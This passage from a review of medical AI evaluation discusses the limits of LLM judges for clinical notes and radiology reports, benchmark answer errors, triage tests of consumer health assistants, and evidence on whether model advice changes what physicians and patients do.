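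The team built 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy with one error. The copy left out a fact from the consultation, such as an antibiotic allergy, in 298 pairs and added or altered a statement in the other 202. They tested eight versions of a judge, which differed in whether the prompt asked about missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times.

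The judges scored the faulty note below the complete one in 79% to 94% of pairs with a false statement, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission (counting ties as half). A judge can check a false statement against the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves nothing in the note to check. The judge first has to work out everything the note should contain, and a prompt that asks "is anything missing?" doesn't list those items.

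In practice, the judge has to decide whether to flag a single note without a complete copy to compare it with. The first two rows below show the best of the eight designs that gave scores and the best that gave yes-or-no verdicts.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no verdict, eight runs | 42.3% | 32.1% |
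| List the facts, then check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks, with more reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The third method replaces the open question with many closed ones. A model lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note, and another step grades each fact's importance. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if a critical fact is missing.

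The last step matters because an average would hide the omission. With about 38 facts per note, one missing fact lowers the share of facts present by less than three percentage points. On a held-out set of notes, applying a cut-off to that average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same rate of false alarms.

An automated search for better prompts produced the fourth method, which uses much the same procedure. It costs about a tenth as much per note but doesn't identify the missing fact.

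Suppose 20 of 100 notes contain an omission. Listing and checking facts separately would flag about five of those 20 and two of the 80 complete notes. The single prompt would flag about seven of the 20 and five of the 80. Both methods do better on critical omissions, with separate listing and checking catching 40% and the single prompt 59%. Both do badly when the note still mentions the fact under another heading, where a careful reader could find it.

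These rates depend on the judge and the notes. A Gemini model with an ordinary prompt caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, so some newer judges may need less help. Like the other judges, though, it was much better at finding false statements than omissions. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the false alarm rate rose to 22% for the fact list and 44% for the single prompt. After the team reset the single prompt's threshold on those notes, the prompt caught 32% of omissions with a 5% false alarm rate. A hospital would also need to set the threshold on its own notes.

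Detecting false statements may also be harder outside the team's own test. The best of the eight designs had a paired score of 0.939 on the statements the team had added or altered, but 0.827 on MEDEC's physician-curated errors. But MEDEC has no transcripts, so the judge had to rely on medical knowledge instead of comparing two texts. The lower score may reflect that harder task as well as more realistic errors.

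DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found a similar weakness in language models used to judge answers to patients' questions. Apart from one set-up in which the judge and the reference labels used the same criteria, the judges ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one 49% to 66% of the time. When a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their descriptions of what was missing fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. For one question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights falling on the abdomen, while the judge's comments identified a lack of advice on when to stop exercising. A developer who followed those comments would not address the clinician's concern.

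Clinicians miss errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors, but they caught omissions about as often as false statements.

### Significant and harmless differences in radiology reports

Judges of radiology reports tend to make the opposite mistake, treating harmless differences as serious. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on *ReEvalMed*'s 400 pairs of reports with significant or harmless changes. In one version of the test, the judge found and classified the differences in a single step. In the other, it listed the differences, then rated each one separately. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of four judges classified correctly.

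| Judge | Significant, one step | Harmless, one step | Significant, two steps | Harmless, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 84.0 | 98.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5 | 42.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 79.5 |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 100.0 | 23.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 |

These judges are far better than text-overlap scores at finding significant errors, but their false alarms would be a burden in practice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports have a significant error and the other 900 differ harmlessly from their references. In one step, GPT-5.1 would flag about 99 of the reports with significant errors and 518 of the harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flag about 92 and 144, respectively.

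Splitting the task into two steps helped GPT-5.1 but made Claude much more likely to flag harmless changes. Lu and colleagues conclude that the second step mostly replaces one kind of mistake with the other.

The scoring rule may make the judges look harsher than they are. Lu and colleagues count a judge as correct on a harmless pair only if it lists at least one difference and calls it insignificant. A judge that found no difference worth mentioning would get no credit, although a radiologist might respond the same way.

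The team also trained a small model, MedGemma-4B, on 4,000 synthetic pairs. It correctly classified 75.5% of the significant errors and 80.0% of the harmless changes in one step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions for those synthetic pairs after analyzing the test examples. The instructions prohibited copying, but results on unrelated reports would be more convincing.

### When the reference answer is wrong

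A model judge that follows its reference will repeat the reference's mistakes. Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 clinician-written reference notes with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Most discrepancies were missing facts.

MedCalc-Bench, the test of medical calculations, has a similar problem. Krohn-Grimberghe found errors in its code, and its answers also depend on values that GPT-4 extracted from the patient notes. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the 1,047 test answers in the benchmark's first release. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro work out each answer five times from the note and the question. The model could use web search and code but could not see the original answer. The researchers kept a new answer only when at least four runs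 agreed or nearly agreed.

This produced 887 answers. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 cases Gemini concluded that the note didn't allow the calculation. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the question asked for a sodium correction meant for high blood glucose, but the patient's glucose was low.

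Three physicians then calculated 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. Their answers matched the new ones in 37 cases and the original ones in ten. If the original answers were wrong as often among all 286 disputed answers, about 22% of the test set would be wrong, not counting the 160 cases that Gemini couldn't settle.

Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. Part of that rise may come from shared mistakes, because most of the new answers come from Gemini, and another model that misreads a note the same way would be marked correct. The comparison also excludes the cases on which Gemini's runs disagreed, which are probably harder. The benchmark's developers have since released two updates.

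### Which checks still need a clinician

Language models can already extract a stated decision, such as a level of urgency, from thousands of answers and compare the results. But a model that randomly gets 3% of yes-or-no decisions wrong will make identical decisions appear to differ about 6% of the time. The same model should therefore also extract the decisions for the repeated-input baseline, so that the baseline includes this error too.

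A judge can also apply a specific written criterion or compare a note's statements with a transcript, provided clinicians have checked its verdicts on a local sample. The same judge should grade every version of a model. Clinicians still need to write the criteria, decide which facts should change a recommendation, define what makes an error serious, and settle disputed references. In Fox and colleagues' study, two models rating the importance of the same facts had a kappa of only 0.18. A different pair, using a written rubric on a larger set of facts, had a kappa of 0.66.

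The audit of MedCalc-Bench offers a practical way to divide the work, with models checking everything and physicians examining the cases where the answers conflict. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the outputs that the judge approved, since errors that every model misses won't produce a conflict.

Such a sample lets a hospital estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and correct the total number of flags:

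$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example of 1,000 radiology reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flag about 236, or 23.6%. With a sensitivity of 91.5% and a specificity of 84%, the formula gives the true rate of reports with a significant error, 10%. But it doesn't identify which 92 of the 236 flagged reports contain one, so a radiologist would still have to read them.

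## Do test results predict what happens when people use the models?

Advice that changes with a patient's wording does harm only if someone acts on it. Most of the tests described so far assess only the model's answer, not whether a patient then decides to go to hospital or a doctor decides to order a scan.

### From a changed answer to harm

Suppose 10,000 patients write to a model about their symptoms. For 10% of them, their wording gets them different advice than a plain description of the same facts would. The table uses invented figures to show what happens to these patients.

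| Step | Share of those remaining | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| The wording changes the advice (*F*) | 10% | 1,000 |
| The new advice is unsafe (*W*) | 20% | 200 |
| The patient acts on it (*A*) | 50% | 100 |
| Nobody corrects the mistake in time (*N*) | 10% | 10 |

In symbols, with a vertical bar meaning "given that":

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(F) \times P(W \mid F) \times P(A \mid F, W) \times P(N \mid F, W, A)$$

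The harm rate is 0.1%, a hundredth of the flip rate. A model with a flip rate of only 5% would harm 15 people instead of 10 if 60% of its changes were unsafe.

The calculation leaves out unsafe advice that never changes. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested a model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms. Nearly deterministic settings made its answers more reproducible, but it still recommended less urgent care than patients with warning signs needed.

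### Tests of consumer health assistants

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers the public's health questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

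In half of the cases, the physicians who set the answers accepted two neighbouring levels. In these cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses (32 of 240) with the reassuring comment and 3.3% without it. Only 2 of the 32 shifted responses fell outside the range the physicians accepted (under 1% of the 240), partly because a shift of one level often lands on the other accepted answer. In cases with a single correct level, the comment had no significant effect.

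The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%). All 64 responses come from four cases covering two illnesses, asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the assistant made no under-triage errors in 128 responses. The 52% therefore doesn't estimate the share of real emergencies it would miss.

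The figure also depends on how the model has to answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same four cases.

| Message | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original test prompt | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording without the answer rules | Free text | 35% |
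| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| The same rewritten message | One letter only | 21% |

Every free-text answer counted as under-triage was given the "24 to 48 hours" level. These answers told patients to be seen the same day, but the scale has no same-day level. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report, for example by telling them to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. The original test prompt didn't allow the model to ask questions, and none of the formats let the patient reply.

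Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage rate comes from how it was measured. They also acknowledge that the models wrote a new answer for each format, so the advice may have differed. A conditional plan protects only a patient who reads it, can make the measurement it calls for and acts on the result. In a separate test on an asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it wrote freely.

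Testing a model through a developer's interface, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues did, can also miss faults in the finished product. ChatGPT Health sometimes shows a banner with a link to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with messages about a 27-year-old man with suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, and in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Normal laboratory results don't make such a patient safer, so the assistant failed an invariance test in a case where losing the banner could matter a great deal.

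Under-triage also varies between assistants. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a 2026 comparison, reports rates of 10.0% for ChatGPT, 15.6% for Gemini and 22.2% for the Chinese chatbot Doubao.

### What patients say, and what they do with the answer

Most of these tests give the model a complete and orderly case, but patients often leave things out. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that begin with a vague message. One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and only later mentions having diabetes and skipping insulin, which suggests ketoacidosis.

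The team tested three models on each case. In nine of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. In the vomiting case, none of the models began by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines. When told to ask questions first, the models gave no early advice in any of the 12 conversations, but only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply. The models corrected most of the unsafe plans that patients stated, such as going to sleep and waiting it out (eight of nine without the instruction). With four cases and one run of each, the study shows that the problem occurs but can't measure how common it is.

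A much larger study suggests that people using a model can do far worse than the model does alone. In this randomised study of 1,298 members of the public (Bean and colleagues, 2026, cited by Hua and colleagues), the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. This gap of more than 60 percentage points is far larger than most of the effects of rewording in earlier sections.

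Ramaswamy and colleagues, citing research with real users, note that people under-report their symptoms and misapply even correct advice. A rewording test that keeps every fact in the message can't detect either problem. Removing facts one at a time and checking whether the model asks for them would at least test how it handles an incomplete message.

There is little evidence on how often patients follow a triage tool's advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 review that is not limited to language models, describes one study in which 53% of patients a tool rated as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. Some may have sought care elsewhere or not needed an emergency visit. In another study, six of the ten people advised to seek more care than they needed intended to follow the advice. None of the reviewed studies attributed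 a serious adverse event to automated triage.

### What physicians do with a model's advice

When a physician stands between the model and the patient, both good and bad advice can get lost. In the randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two under each of three conditions:

- internet search and standard references, but no AI
- a chat window with GPT-5.4
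- any resource, including commercial medical AI tools

The order varied between physicians, who wrote 606 plans in all. Plans did significantly better on NOHARM's severity-weighted score in both conditions that allowed AI. Wu and colleagues show the size of the gain only in a graph and describe it as minor compared with the gap between unaided physicians and leading models.

Many physicians barely used the model. They messaged GPT-5.4 in 220 of the 404 cases where they were allowed to, and the median was one message. In the third condition, some used other tools instead. When physicians did consult GPT-5.4, they often left out appropriate actions it had proposed. The paper calls the number of these omissions substantial, but again gives the rates only in a graph.

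A model's benefit shrinks quickly when physicians don't always consult it or accept its suggestions. Suppose that in 20% of cases, a model would suggest a critical action the physician would otherwise miss. If the physician consults it 55% of the time and accepts half of its suggestions, the plan improves in only 5.5% of cases (0.20 × 0.55 × 0.50).

The scoring may also exaggerate the physicians' shortfall. Language models produced NOHARM's list of actions, so a good action that only a physician thought of might earn no credit. Physicians may not write down routine steps that they would take anyway.

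Physicians who ignore some of a model's advice may still follow bad advice. NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises medical research, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive ChatGPT suggestions that were either error-free or contained planted, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the suggestions, and the group with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

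Health workers in Nigeria were also poor at choosing which advice to follow. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 patient visits at two clinics. A health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient, wrote a plan, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and treated them, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care.

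The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it, so the health workers could change their plans a lot without improving them much. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients.

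Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Someone who reads only the notes can't see what the health worker failed to ask or record, so a better-written plan may look like better care. NOHARM also scores written plans, and its gains might shrink if the graders could examine the patients.

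### Outcomes for patients

The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Its AI Consult tool checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 visits in all. Physicians who read the notes found fewer errors by clinicians who had the tool, but the outcomes that patients reported did not differ significantly.

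A later randomised trial covered nearly 10,000 patient visits at 16 of the clinics, with OpenAI's GPT-4o checking the notes, according to Michigan Public (2026). NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that clinicians made better decisions but short-term outcomes did not change significantly. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

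The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit. A simple trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8%. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting modest gains in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

### When the steps depend on each other

Researchers could try to estimate harm by taking a flip rate from one study, the share of patients who follow advice from another, and the share of mistakes that doctors catch from a third. But multiplying these averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of the patients have clear symptoms and half have vague ones:

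| | Clear symptoms | Vague symptoms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice changes to something unsafe | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Patient acts on it | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Harm | 0.02% | 3.6% | 1.8% |

Multiplying the three averages gives a harm rate of 0.75%, less than half the true rate of 1.8%. The estimate is too low because the patients most likely to get unsafe advice are also the most likely to follow it and the least likely to have it corrected.

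The circumstances that change a model's advice can plausibly affect whether the change causes harm. A relative who plays down the symptoms can shift the model's advice and also persuade the patient to stay at home. A patient who doesn't realise that skipped insulin matters may not mention it, and may see nothing wrong with advice to rest. The link can also reduce harm, as when advice changes mainly in borderline cases where either answer is acceptable.

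No study yet measures every step from a model's test results to patient outcomes, and none seems to have tested prospectively whether models with worse flip rates or severity scores lead to worse care. The Kenyan studies recorded outcomes but not whether the tool's advice was stable. The NOHARM study used written cases, so it had no patients to follow up.

A hospital could measure most of the steps in the same patients by saving each message, running reworded versions through the model without showing anyone the results, having clinicians judge the changed answers, and recording what each patient did. The rate of harm would still be hard to estimate precisely. At the rate in the first example, a study of 10,000 patients would be expected to find ten cases of harm, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 18 per 10,000.
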